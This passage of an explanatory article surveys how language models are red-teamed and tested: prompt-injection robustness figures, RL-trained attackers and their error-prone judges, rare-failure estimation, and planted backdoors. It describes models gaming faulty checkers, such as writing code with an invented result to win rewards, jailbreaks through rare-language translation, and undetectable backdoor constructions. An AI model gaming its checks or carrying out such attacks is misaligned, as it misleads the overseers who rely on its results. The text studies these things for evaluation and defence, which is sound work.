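OpenAI continued to scale up this approach for GPT-6. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attack queries, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of attacks that succeeded fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. GPT-6 Sol, another model of the new generation, improved less. It resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks in October, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

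In OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests, half the prompts came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Its jailbreak tests with longer conversations used attackers quite different from those used in training. Astra did better than earlier models on these tests too. Testing against new attackers is a stronger check than testing against new attacks from an attacker used in training, although OpenAI built all the attackers itself.

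The security company Gray Swan tested Astra with 1,810 selected attacks from its prompt injection arena. The estimated probability that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the harmful behaviours tested, was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This roughly threefold drop is much smaller than the one OpenAI measured. The two drops can't be compared exactly because the scenarios and counting methods differ, but the pattern is what one would expect if Astra had improved most against the kind of attacks it trained on. Gray Swan's attacks were also fixed in advance, and an attacker that could adapt to Astra might succeed more often.

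Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, described a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed to extract a secret from an email agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Willison concluded that the labs' training makes such attacks much harder, but advised against using agents where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to give the next attacker a better learning signal. This is plausible as long as the attacker still succeeds sometimes, because a harder target forces it to find new approaches. But at a success rate of 0.21% per query, an attacker that made only one attempt at a time would succeed about once in 476 tries. Future versions of GPT-Red will depend even more on refining their drafts, and on weaker defenders against which partial progress still earns a reward.

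## When the failure signal is wrong

The calculator that judges the three-digit adder makes no mistakes. Suppose a tester replaces it with a judge that wrongly reports a failure for one in 1,000 correct answers. The adder still fails on one question in 10,000. In a million random questions, the judge reports the 100 real errors and about 1,000 false ones, so about 91% of the attacker's rewards are for questions the adder answered correctly.

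If the target fails with probability *p* and the judge catches every failure but also reports a fraction *a* of the correct answers, the false share of the rewards is

$$\frac{a(1-p)}{p+a(1-p)}.$$

*a* has to fall to about 1 in 10,000 for half of the adder's reported failures to be real, and to 1 in 90,000 for 90% of them to be real. False reports matter less as the attacker improves. Once 10% of its attempts make the target fail, the original judge's false reports account for less than 1% of the rewards. They do most of their damage early in training, when the attacker's next attempts depend on a few rewards.

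Judges of chatbot replies are much less accurate than this. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four of them with human labels on 596 replies, about 45% of which were harmful. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. This implies that it flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. If only one reply in 10,000 were harmful, a judge with the same error rates would make more than 1,600 false reports for every true one. The real number would probably be lower, because plain refusals are easier to classify than the replies in this test.

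### Errors that an attacker can learn

If the false reports are random, no kind of question earns them more often than any other, so on average they don't push the attacker in any direction. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) predicts that under random errors a model still improves as long as the judge rewards a real success more often than a non-success. The adder's judge meets this condition, since it rewards 100% of real successes and 0.1% of non-successes. But the prediction describes average behaviour, and an attacker whose first eleven rewards include ten false ones may go a long time without making progress.

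Now suppose the false reports follow a pattern. The adder writes the sum 1000 as "1,000", and the judge accepts only "1000". There are 999 questions with this sum. If the adder's real errors are the 100 from the earlier example, where both numbers end in 5 and add up to 1000, the other 899 questions produce false reports. The attacker soon learns to write only questions with this sum, and the judge reports a failure every time. Only about a tenth of these failures are real, and training doesn't steer the attacker toward them, because every question already earns the maximum reward.

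*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) tested both situations by adding errors to a correct checker and using it to train models to solve arithmetic problems. Random errors mostly delayed learning. When the checker accepted any answer that contained a chosen word, the effect depended on the word. With "Certainly", the model opened its answers with the word and still did mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", it learned to write code followed by an invented result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, reports final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with the correct checker.

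A checker's error rate before training poorly predicted how much it would harm the trained models. One checker accepted answers that were slightly too high or slightly too low. Another accepted errors in only one direction, so it was wrong less often at the start, but the models trained with it ended up worse.

### False rewards in a bank's attacker

Liu, Kemik and colleagues (2026) encountered these problems at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia while training an attacker against language models protected by filters (*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*). In each round, the attacker makes 12 attempts at each of 4 goals. A scorer rates how well the target complied with its rules, from 0 to 1, and the attacker's reward is 1 minus this score. A score below 0.25 counts as a failure of the target. The program removes near-duplicates, compares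 the attempts at each goal with one another, much as GRPO does, and updates the attacker. The reported runs lasted 50 rounds, or 2,400 attempts.

The scorer depends on what the attacker is trying to do:

| Attacker's aim | Scorer |
|---|---|
| Make the target break its policies | A language model gives a grade |
| Make it break one particular policy | A language model gives a grade and vetoes unrelated violations |
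| Extract the target's instructions | A program looks for matching eight-item sequences |
| Hide personal data from a detector | The detector's own confidence, token by token |
| Get inconsistent service | A statistic compares the results of reworded requests |
| Make the target refuse needlessly | A program checks for a refusal |

In early tests, the researchers checked apparent successes by hand and found that the rewards could overstate the number of real successes. Some of the excess came from faults in the test system. The program now treats an empty reply or an unreadable score as full compliance and leaves that attempt out of training.

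The reward for hiding personal data had a different weakness. The attacker has to include a given value, such as a phone number, in a text that the detector then fails to flag. If it leaves the number out or changes the last digit, the detector may have missed nothing, but the attempt still looks like a success. The repaired reward pays nothing unless a direct comparison finds the value in the text. A direct comparison can also reject valid attempts that write the number with unusual characters or spacing, so Liu and colleagues tested other checkers on 800 cases from the attacker:

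| Checker | Missed a value that was present | Accepted a text without the value | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text recognition and matching | 19.0% | 5.0% | 0.32 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 3.6 s |
| Jev, a model built for decisions | 3.0% | 2.5% | 0.18 s |

Even Jev's 2.5% is risky if the attacker can learn which altered values get through.

The third fault was giving the attacker credit for a failure other than the one it was asked to cause. In the paper's invented example, the goal is to get a recipe for chocolate cake, but the target gives out someone's email address and phone number. The researchers picked out 274 cases in which Opus reported a success but its written explanation suggested this mistake. One researcher reviewed all 274 and found that the target had never done what the goal required. Jev rejected 223 of them. However, in a broader set of replies, it rejected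 a third of the failures that Opus had reported, and nobody knows how many of those were real. Another model, Laya, agreed with Opus 92.3% of the time after training on Opus's verdicts, but a model trained this way can copy Opus's mistakes.

Liu and colleagues do not report success rates from before and after the repairs, and they did not train an attacker with the alternative judges, so the effect of the false rewards on what the attacker learned is unknown. The 274 cases also can't show how common the mistake is, because the researchers selected them for looking suspicious.

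### How a reported failure can be false

The simplest case is an invalid input, such as asking the adder for "12+cat", where any answer will look wrong. The altered phone number is also an invalid input, because the attacker did not give the detector the intended task.

A judge can also mark a correct answer wrong, for example because the target wrote "0.5" and the answer key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, of which 38.5% were correct. Such a mistake deprives a model learning mathematics of a reward it earned, but it rewards an attacker for a failure that didn't happen.

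Sometimes the input already contains the forbidden output. Suppose a chatbot must never write the word "pineapple", and the attacker asks it to correct the spelling of a sentence about pineapples. The reply will contain the word only because the attacker supplied it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) saw an attacker learn this trick when they let it include the target phrase in its input. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) report a related error in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They tested attacks that translate a harmful request into a less common language. When they counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success, the success rate was 96.0%, but a language model that graded the content of the replies put it at 2.7%. In 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed from one target, the target had only translated the request back into English.

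Finally, the target may make a random slip. If it answers 300+400 correctly 999 times and wrongly once, the wrong answer is real, but we learn almost nothing about that question from it. Whether it should count depends on the purpose of the test. A car maker cares about a crash even if it never happens again. But an attacker rewarded for the arithmetic slip will write more questions like 300+400, which the target gets wrong no more often than others. Still, repeating a request makes at least one slip more likely. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 harmful requests a hundred times, with no attack, and the stricter judge found at least one harmful reply to half of them.

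### What each check costs

| Check | What it removes | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Invalid inputs and copied outputs | Cases that no rule describes | Writing rules for each task |
| Second judge | Mistakes that only the first judge makes | Mistakes that both make | A model call per reported failure |
| Repeated trials | Random slips | Mistakes the judge makes every time | More queries to the target |
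| Human review | Most clear mistakes | Disputed cases | People's time |
| Graded rubric | Success at the wrong goal | The grading model's own mistakes | A capable model has to grade every attempt |

Programs usually take the fewest resources to run once someone has written the rules, and they can run before the target does. Wallace and colleagues included such programs in GPT-Red's validity checks.

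A second judge also adds little computation if it checks only reported failures. If it confirms 90% of the adder's 100 real reports and 1% of its 1,000 false ones, 90 real and 10 false reports remain, at the expense of 1,100 extra checks in a million attempts. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics system that consults a small model only when a rule-based checker rejects an answer. This added 6% to the time per training step.

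The calculation assumes that the two judges make independent mistakes, but judges often make the same ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, one study found that votes from nine leading models carried only about as much information as two independent votes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) collected human labels for 6,642 replies to attacks and found that four safety judges did little better than chance. Sometimes the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Another judge had already marked every reply in the set as a successful attack, which made the test harder than usual, but these are also the replies that an attacker is rewarded for. Using different kinds of judges may help more than adding similar ones. Padmakumar and colleagues found that an attacker exploited the reward more when they trained it on a single detector than when they used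 varied language-model judges.

Repeating a trial can mean getting a new response from the target, a new verdict from the judge, or rerunning the whole attack. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, and measured success fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they removed the randomness from the judge, so the extra verdicts had mainly filtered out the judge's inconsistency. A judge without randomness can still be wrong ten times in a row. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), rejudging identical replies changed between 1% and 8% of the labels, while rerunning the attack changed the results much more. Requiring too many repeats can also reject real failures, since an input that makes the target fail half the time has only about a one-in-1,000 chance of doing so ten times in a row.

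Many testers count a case as a success if any of many attempts works. If the judge wrongly reports a failure once in 1,000 attempts, a target that never fails has a 63% chance of at least one reported failure in 1,000 attempts. Schwinn and colleagues examined an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. It had the highest success rate against one small model, but the lowest after they multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its reported successes that people had confirmed. They recommend collecting several reported successes per request instead of stopping at the first.

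People can read every reported success while there are few, but later they can only read a sample. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) used one judge for training and another for the final test, then had three experts rate 132 of the exchanges. A separate final judge can reveal that an attacker has exploited the first one, but only after training ends. Egashira and colleagues tried using the correct checker in some of the training steps. Using it in one step in ten prevented most of the harm from errors that had only limited a model's improvement. Preventing a collapse required using it in every second step, and even then the model usually kept triggering the faulty checker.

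### Grading the attack as well as the reply

In June 2026, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, built several of these checks into the reward for a GRPO attacker at Microsoft. A language model, GPT-4.1, grades the target's reply from 0 to 10 on how well it fits the goal (*a*), how harmful it is (*c*) and how detailed it is (*d*). The reward is

$$\frac{a(c+d)}{200}.$$

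A reply with *c* = 8 and *d* = 6 earns 0.70 if it fits the goal perfectly, but only 0.07 if *a* is 1. The multiplication therefore guards against the problem Liu and colleagues found, where replies earned credit for the wrong goal. The reward also gives partial credit.

A second reward, with half the weight, grades the attacker's own message. It uses the same formula, with faithfulness to the goal in place of *a*, and adherence to the assigned strategy and coherence in place of *c* and *d*. Without this reward, the attacker could drift to an easier goal. A program sets it to zero if the message contains code blocks, headings or numbered lists, because these suggest that the attacker has answered the harmful request itself instead of getting the target to do so. The method standardises the two rewards separately within each group before adding them, so that a reward with little variation still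 influences training.

For the final test, the researchers switched to the kind of classifier that Gao had examined. On one benchmark, the reported success rate of their best attacker rose from 60% before training to 91% after. If Gao's error rates applied here, they would hardly change the 91%, because false reports matter little when most attempts succeed. But the experiments do not separately measure how many false successes the second reward or the program prevented. The rewards also did not make the attacks more varied, and the attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches.

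### Failures that the judge misses

Making a judge stricter can cause the opposite error, where it misses real failures. Gao also tested three small general-purpose language models as judges. Between 81% and 94% of the replies they flagged were harmful, but they caught only 6% to 65% of all the harmful replies. With the adder, a judge that catches 6% of the errors would reward the attacker once in about 170,000 attempts instead of once in 10,000. The attacker would need about 17 times as many queries to get a first useful group, even though the target is no more reliable.

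A longer search can make up for a judge that misses failures at random, but not for one that always misses the same kind, because the attacker never earns a reward for that kind and learns to look elsewhere. Egashira and colleagues had a checker reject every correct answer written in English. Training stalled at first, but one model learned to answer in Chinese and its accuracy recovered. An attacker could adapt in the same way by concentrating on failures that the judge recognises, which would keep its measured success rate high but narrow the range of failures it finds.

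Missed failures are also harder to audit than false reports. People can read all 1,100 of the adder's reported failures, but a random sample of 10,000 passed attempts would contain at most about one missed failure. For much the same reason, Schwinn and colleagues had people label only replies that a judge had already flagged. It is more practical to collect replies that people have confirmed as failures, perhaps from a weaker version of the target, and count how many the judge flags.

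## Random sampling, exhaustive testing and statistical estimates

Random probing measures how often a target fails in ordinary use, which an attack success rate does not, but it works only if failures are common enough to turn up. By the rule of three, a model that answers a billion queries a day could pass 10,000 random tests and still fail 300,000 times a day. Several research groups have looked for ways to estimate much lower failure rates with a limited number of queries and no trained attacker.

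### Billions of samples as an answer key

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared such methods on models small enough that the true probabilities could be found by random sampling. The models were transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with one, two or four layers. A "failure" meant that the model rated one particular token as the most likely to come next. The researchers chose this token because it was a rare output, not because it was harmful. The inputs were random strings of 21 to 34 tokens in eight styles, such as Python code and Spanish text.

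For each model and style, they ran 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion), or roughly 100 billion runs in total. They picked 256 tokens with measured rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and allowed each estimation method 65,536 runs. The measured rates used to check the estimates are imprecise at the low end, since a token with a rate of 1 in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

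Two of the methods used importance sampling, as Uesato and colleagues had done for driving and humanoid agents. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to build a proposal distribution that makes the failure more common. The gradients indicate how much the target token's score would change if the input had a different token in a given position. The simpler method averages these effects over many inputs and makes the tokens that raise the score more frequent in each position. It can miss failures that depend on a combination of tokens, for example if the target token is the model's first choice only when the last two tokens of the input match. The other method takes a random walk through the inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target token a high score. Both methods can use near misses, because the score rises before the target token becomes the model's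 first choice.

Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if it finds no failures, but the alternative, *activation extrapolation*, doesn't need to find any. Activations are the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. The main version of the method records the activations just before the output for many random inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts.

Suppose, to simplify, that the model outputs the target token only when both parts are unusually large, and that each part is large once in 10,000 inputs. If the parts are independent, both are large once in 100 million inputs. A sample of 65,536 inputs will almost certainly not contain such a case, but it will contain six or seven inputs with a large first part and about as many with a large second part. The method combines every first part with every second part, which makes 4.3 billion artificial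 cases. About 43 of these have two large parts, which matches the true rate of 1 in 100 million.

A cruder version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and uses the area under the curve's tail as the estimate.

To score an estimate *q* against the true rate *p*, the researchers used the penalty

$$\frac{p}{q}-\ln\frac{p}{q}-1.$$

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. On average, both importance sampling methods beat the main version of activation extrapolation. The bell curve method performed worst, barely better than giving the same well-chosen number for every token. The simpler importance sampling method did better on the smaller models and the random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

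Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true rates, partly because the penalty is infinite for an estimate of zero. In practice, a tester doesn't know the true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the estimates without this adjustment by using a penalty that stays finite at zero. They report that searching through inputs often finds no failures for the rarest tokens. Activation extrapolation avoids zeros but tends to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts are not necessarily independent. Their method, which moves through the space of activations in stages, did better on two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, activation extrapolation could score better because its errors are mostly overestimates,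 so a developer who fears missing a catastrophic failure might prefer it even though it is less accurate.

All these methods need access that few outside testers have. Both kinds of importance sampling require gradients and the exact probability of each input in ordinary use, so the researchers drew every token independently, although tokens in real users' text depend on one another. The main version of activation extrapolation requires the activations and the output layer's parameters, while the bell-curve method needs only the model's scores for all tokens. The failures were also much simpler than the ones that worry developers, since each was a single forbidden token that a filter could easily block.

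Although importance sampling performed best, the researchers remained more interested in activation extrapolation. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a summary by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where they did the work, says this is why they didn't try more advanced sampling methods. Some failures are practically impossible to find, but their probability is easy to estimate. Suppose a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that nobody can work backwards from. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to calculate by treating the hash as random.

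### Forecasting from the riskiest queries in a small test

A language model's replies are usually partly random, so a query that gets a refusal in a test may get a harmful reply once in a million tries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance that a given query produces the failure the query's *elicitation probability*. Even if every reply in a test passes, these probabilities show which queries were most likely to produce the failure.

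In most of their experiments, the researchers chose a specific failing reply and calculated the probability that the model would give it, as in the investigator work. This takes one run per query and requires the model's token probabilities, but not its gradients or activations.

The forecast relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues convert each query's probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and assume that the scores follow the shape known as Gumbel. On a graph of the scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score then falls in a straight line. If *Q*(*n*) is the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches, the straight line means that

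$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

for some constants *C* and *k*. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger *n*.

Suppose a test of 1,000 queries gives the first two rows of this table. −ln *Q* falls by 30% from the first row to the second, and the forecast applies the same reduction to each further tenfold increase.

| Share of queries | −ln *Q* | Elicitation probability | Source |
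|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 2 in a billion | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14 | 8 in 10 million | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.8 | 1 in 18,000 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 6.9 | 1 in 950 | Forecast |

So the riskiest of 100,000 queries would be over a thousand times as likely to cause a failure as the riskiest query in the test. This result depends heavily on the slope of the line, which comes from only ten queries. If the reduction were 25% per step instead of 30%, the last figure would be 1 in 2,600.

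To check the extreme-value method, the researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. On average, the forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. 72% of them were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of just the riskiest, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also produced more forecasts that were too low, which give false reassurance. This happened 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

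They also forecast the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 replies would fail. Forecasts based on 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. The chance can be high even if no single query is likely to cause a failure, because many small risks add up.

Counting only one exact reply as a failure misses replies that give the same harmful information in different words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked each reply for a key term. This method needs only the text of the replies, but the experiment took at least a million of them. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5, but failures were much more common here, which leaves less room for large errors.

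The same forecasts can help a tester choose an attacker. The researchers compared two models that write attacks, assuming that one was 10 to 100 times as expensive as the other. The forecasts identified the better way to spend a fixed budget in 63% of cases, and in 79% of cases where the choice made more than a 100-fold difference. Always picking the option that was most often better would have been right in 54% of cases.

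The method has two main limits. The researchers tested extrapolations of up to about three orders of magnitude, but the gap between a test of 1,000 queries and a service that answers billions is at least six. They also assumed that queries in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. An attacker who learns from each refusal and changes the next query breaks this assumption.

### Reaching a rare behaviour in stages

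Subset simulation reaches the failure through a series of lower thresholds, testing at each one instead of extrapolating. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied it to two behaviours that have a natural graded score. The first is failing to stop writing, scored by the length of the reply. The second is repetition, scored by how often short sequences of tokens recur. The paper's method, RARETRAP, needs only the text of the replies.

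RARETRAP starts each prompt from 200 random numbers, which a fixed procedure turns into 40 tokens. The procedure uses the vocabulary and token embeddings of a second model, the *surrogate*. A small change to the numbers tends to give a similar prompt, so the program can try variations of a prompt that drew a long reply. Most prompts are meaningless strings of characters from several scripts.

In one case, the target was OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, which also served as the surrogate. A reply of 20,000 tokens or more counted as a failure. The estimate took three stages:

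1. The program tests 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the replies have at least 479 tokens.
2. It keeps the 100 prompts behind those replies and takes nine small random steps from each. If a step leads to a reply of fewer than 479 tokens, the program stays at the previous prompt. This gives a set of 1,000 prompts whose replies all reach 479 tokens, and the longest tenth of these replies have at least 992.
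3. It repeats the procedure from the 100 best prompts, now with 992 tokens as the minimum. In the resulting set of 1,000, 38.5% of the replies reach 20,000 tokens.

The random steps follow a rule that keeps the prompts in the proportions they would have in a random sample, apart from the minimum length. The three shares can therefore be multiplied:

$$0.1\times0.1\times0.385=0.00385,$$

or about 1 failure in 260 prompts. The program used 1,000 + 900 + 900 = 2,800 queries.

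At this rate, random probing would be a reasonable alternative, since 2,800 random prompts would contain about 11 failures. The advantage of subset simulation grows as failures become rarer, because each tenfold drop in the failure rate adds only 900 queries. If every stage works, estimating a one-in-a-million failure rate takes about 5,500 queries, while random probing needs a million on average to find one failure.

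Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with direct random sampling in four cases, two for each behaviour, and ran RARETRAP five times in each case. The average of the five estimates fell within the 95% confidence interval from direct sampling in all four cases, as did most individual estimates. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in these comparisons and did not check substantially rarer failures, so the calculation for a one-in-a-million failure is an untested prediction.

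The stages can also stall when many prompts in a set have the same score, and these ties can bias the estimate. In one run on another model, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two stages in a row, and the researchers reported no estimate. A pass-or-fail signal would stall the program at the first stage, since nearly every prompt would score 0.

The estimates depend heavily on the prompts. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, an NVIDIA model, gave endless replies 54.5% of the time when it served as its own surrogate and 0.93% of the time when the surrogate was a small Qwen model. The figures are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but Eshra and colleagues warn against reading them as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour. They point to an OpenAI method that comes closer to estimating that rate by simulating realistic use, though it becomes imprecise when failures are very rare.

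### What a failure rate shows and what an attacker shows

A developer who knows the failure rate in ordinary use can work out how many failures to expect. At a billion queries a day, a rate of 1 in 10 million means about 100 failures daily. The developer can consider that number alongside the harm each failure does, or compare it with the number for an earlier version. The developer can't calculate it from an attack success rate, because an attacker may succeed every time with inputs that no user would write.

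The failure rate is a poor guide to how often a model will fail when someone looks for failures on purpose. The three-digit adder is wrong once in 10,000 questions, but a person who discovers the pattern in its errors can make it fail every time. A trained attacker tests for this risk and also finds failures that the developer can study and use for training.

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), an early project at the AI safety lab Redwood Research, shows how differently the two measures can behave. The researchers trained a classifier to reject any story continuation in which a character gets hurt, and counted each injury it let through as a failure. They made the classifier so strict that it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless continuations.

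The researchers then paid people to find failures and trained the classifier on the results. In the first round, people wrote the examples by hand. In the second, a language model paraphrased them. In the third, people used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

| Measure | Before this training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed in a random test, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
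| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The random test contained 100,033 continuations, and at least two people labelled each one, but it could barely measure the errors. Each of the four versions of the classifier missed only two or three injuries. If a version missed two, its true average for a test of this size could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 misses, so the training might have made the classifier several times better or worse without anyone noticing. To detect a halving of the failure rate reliably, the researchers would have needed more than 2 million labelled continuations for each version.

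The time people needed to find a failure doubled, which is a clear improvement, but this measure depends on who is searching. The paid workers tended to submit borderline cases, particularly against the later versions, while the researchers used the same tool with different strategies and found more blatant ones. The doubling is also modest for a project that aimed to rule out every failure, since an ordinary worker could still defeat the final classifier in less than an hour. Ziegler and colleagues also tried and failed to train a language model as the attacker.

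### When a tester can try every input

Exhaustive testing reveals every failure, and from the complete list a tester can calculate the exact failure rate for any distribution of inputs. Whether it is feasible depends mainly on the number of inputs. The table assumes 1,000 tests per second.

| Inputs | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sums of two three-digit numbers | 1 million | 17 minutes |
| Forms with 30 yes-or-no questions | 1.1 billion | 12 days |
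| Strings of two tokens | 2.3 billion | 27 days |
| Sums of two five-digit numbers | 10 billion | 116 days |
| Strings of three tokens | 112 trillion | 3,600 years |
| Strings of 20 tokens | 5 × 10⁹³ | Out of reach |

The rows for strings use the 48,262-token vocabulary of Wu and Hilton's models. Their 4.3 billion runs per setting would have been enough to test every two-token string, but adding a third token multiplies the number of strings by 48,262.

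Testing a few billion inputs is manageable for a small, fast model. Large models are more expensive to test. If each query costs one cent, a million queries cost $10,000 and a billion cost $10 million. Agents are even more expensive because a single test can involve many steps.

The judge also has to be automatic, such as a calculator for a million sums, because two people can't each read a million stories. If the target's answers are partly random, asking each question once is not enough. When the adder gets a particular sum wrong once in 1,000 tries on average, a tester has to ask for that sum about 3,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error. Doing this for all the three-digit sums takes about 3 billion queries.

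Sometimes the set of inputs can be made smaller, for example by having a product accept only a form with fixed options instead of free text. A tester can also take one request and fill in every combination of country and currency, but the result applies only to that wording. Running all 560 cases of a benchmark such as AgentDyn is far from testing every input, because an attacker could plant practically any text in each case.

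### Failures behind a secret trigger

Suppose someone builds an adder that gives a wrong answer only when a certain 20-digit code follows the question. There are 10²⁰ possible codes, so a tester who tries a billion per second will need about 1,600 years on average to find the right one. As with scattered errors, each failed guess rules out one code and provides no information about the rest.

A trained attacker does no better than guessing here, because every attempt earns 0, so every group of attempts gives it nothing to learn from. Graded scores don't help either, since a code with 19 correct digits has the same effect on the adder as a random one. A target curriculum would help only if the weaker versions of the adder accepted more codes.

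A tester who can read the adder's parameters might find the code stored there. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a trigger can stay secret even from a tester with that access. They imagine a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company builds in a *backdoor*, a hidden way to change the classifier's decision on any application through small edits, such as to the last digits of the loan amount.

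The first construction uses a digital signature, a cryptographic tool for proving who wrote a message. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, while anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but can't produce one. The company adds such a check to the classifier, which treats part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. The classifier contains only the public key, so no one can learn how to trigger the backdoor by inspecting its parameters. Seeing examples of triggered applications doesn't help anyone create new ones either.

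The theorem is that no efficient search can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, unless the searcher has the secret key. Like much of modern cryptography, it assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. It doesn't cover a searcher with unlimited computing power, who could try every signature. It also assumes a malicious trainer, so it does not imply that ordinary training produces such triggers.

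This construction hides the trigger, but an expert who examines the parameters might notice that the classifier checks signatures. The second construction hides this evidence too, though only for certain networks with a single hidden layer. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, even with access to all its parameters and training data. However, this backdoor is easier to copy, because someone who sees one application before and after the edit can make the same change to any other.

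The bank would not learn of the backdoor from a failure rate or an attack success rate. Triggered applications practically never occur by chance, so an estimate of the failure rate would correctly be close to zero, and an attacker without the key would find nothing. Activation extrapolation doesn't have to find a failure, and Wu and Hilton suggest using such methods to look for models that behave well only during testing, with an input distribution broad enough to include anything the model might encounter in use. But they tested rates only down to 1 in a billion, and even the 20-digit code is 100 billion times rarer. For the networks in the second construction, the theorem also rules out any efficient estimate that could reveal the backdoor.

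The evidence therefore has to come from outside the search, such as from how the company trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss cryptographic proofs that a trainer followed the agreed procedure. The client would also have to supply the random numbers or verify where they came from. Such proofs take considerably more work than the training itself and are much harder to apply when the client relies on the trainer to design the procedure.

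A client can also try to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Further training may not be enough. The researchers show how to rewrite any network so that ordinary training leaves it unchanged. Another defence adds random noise to each input and averages the classifier's answers. This works if the trigger requires only a small edit, but a company that knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that requires a larger edit.

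Triggers planted through training data are easier to defend against. In much of the research on language models, an attacker plants a trigger by adding training examples labelled according to a secret rule. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a trigger planted only through these labels can't be protected the way a digital signature is. If training can install the rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many such examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure and reconstruct the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every trigger that was effective for the attacker.

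The proof does not cover triggers that someone writes directly into the parameters. *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes the question of whether testers with full access to a model's parameters can find a backdoor designed to be hard to remove.

Even when the proof applies, the defender needs examples of inputs that set off the trigger, and a tester who has seen only passes has none. Kaneko suggests that investigations of real incidents could supply them, but the defender would then have no evidence of the trigger until someone had used it.
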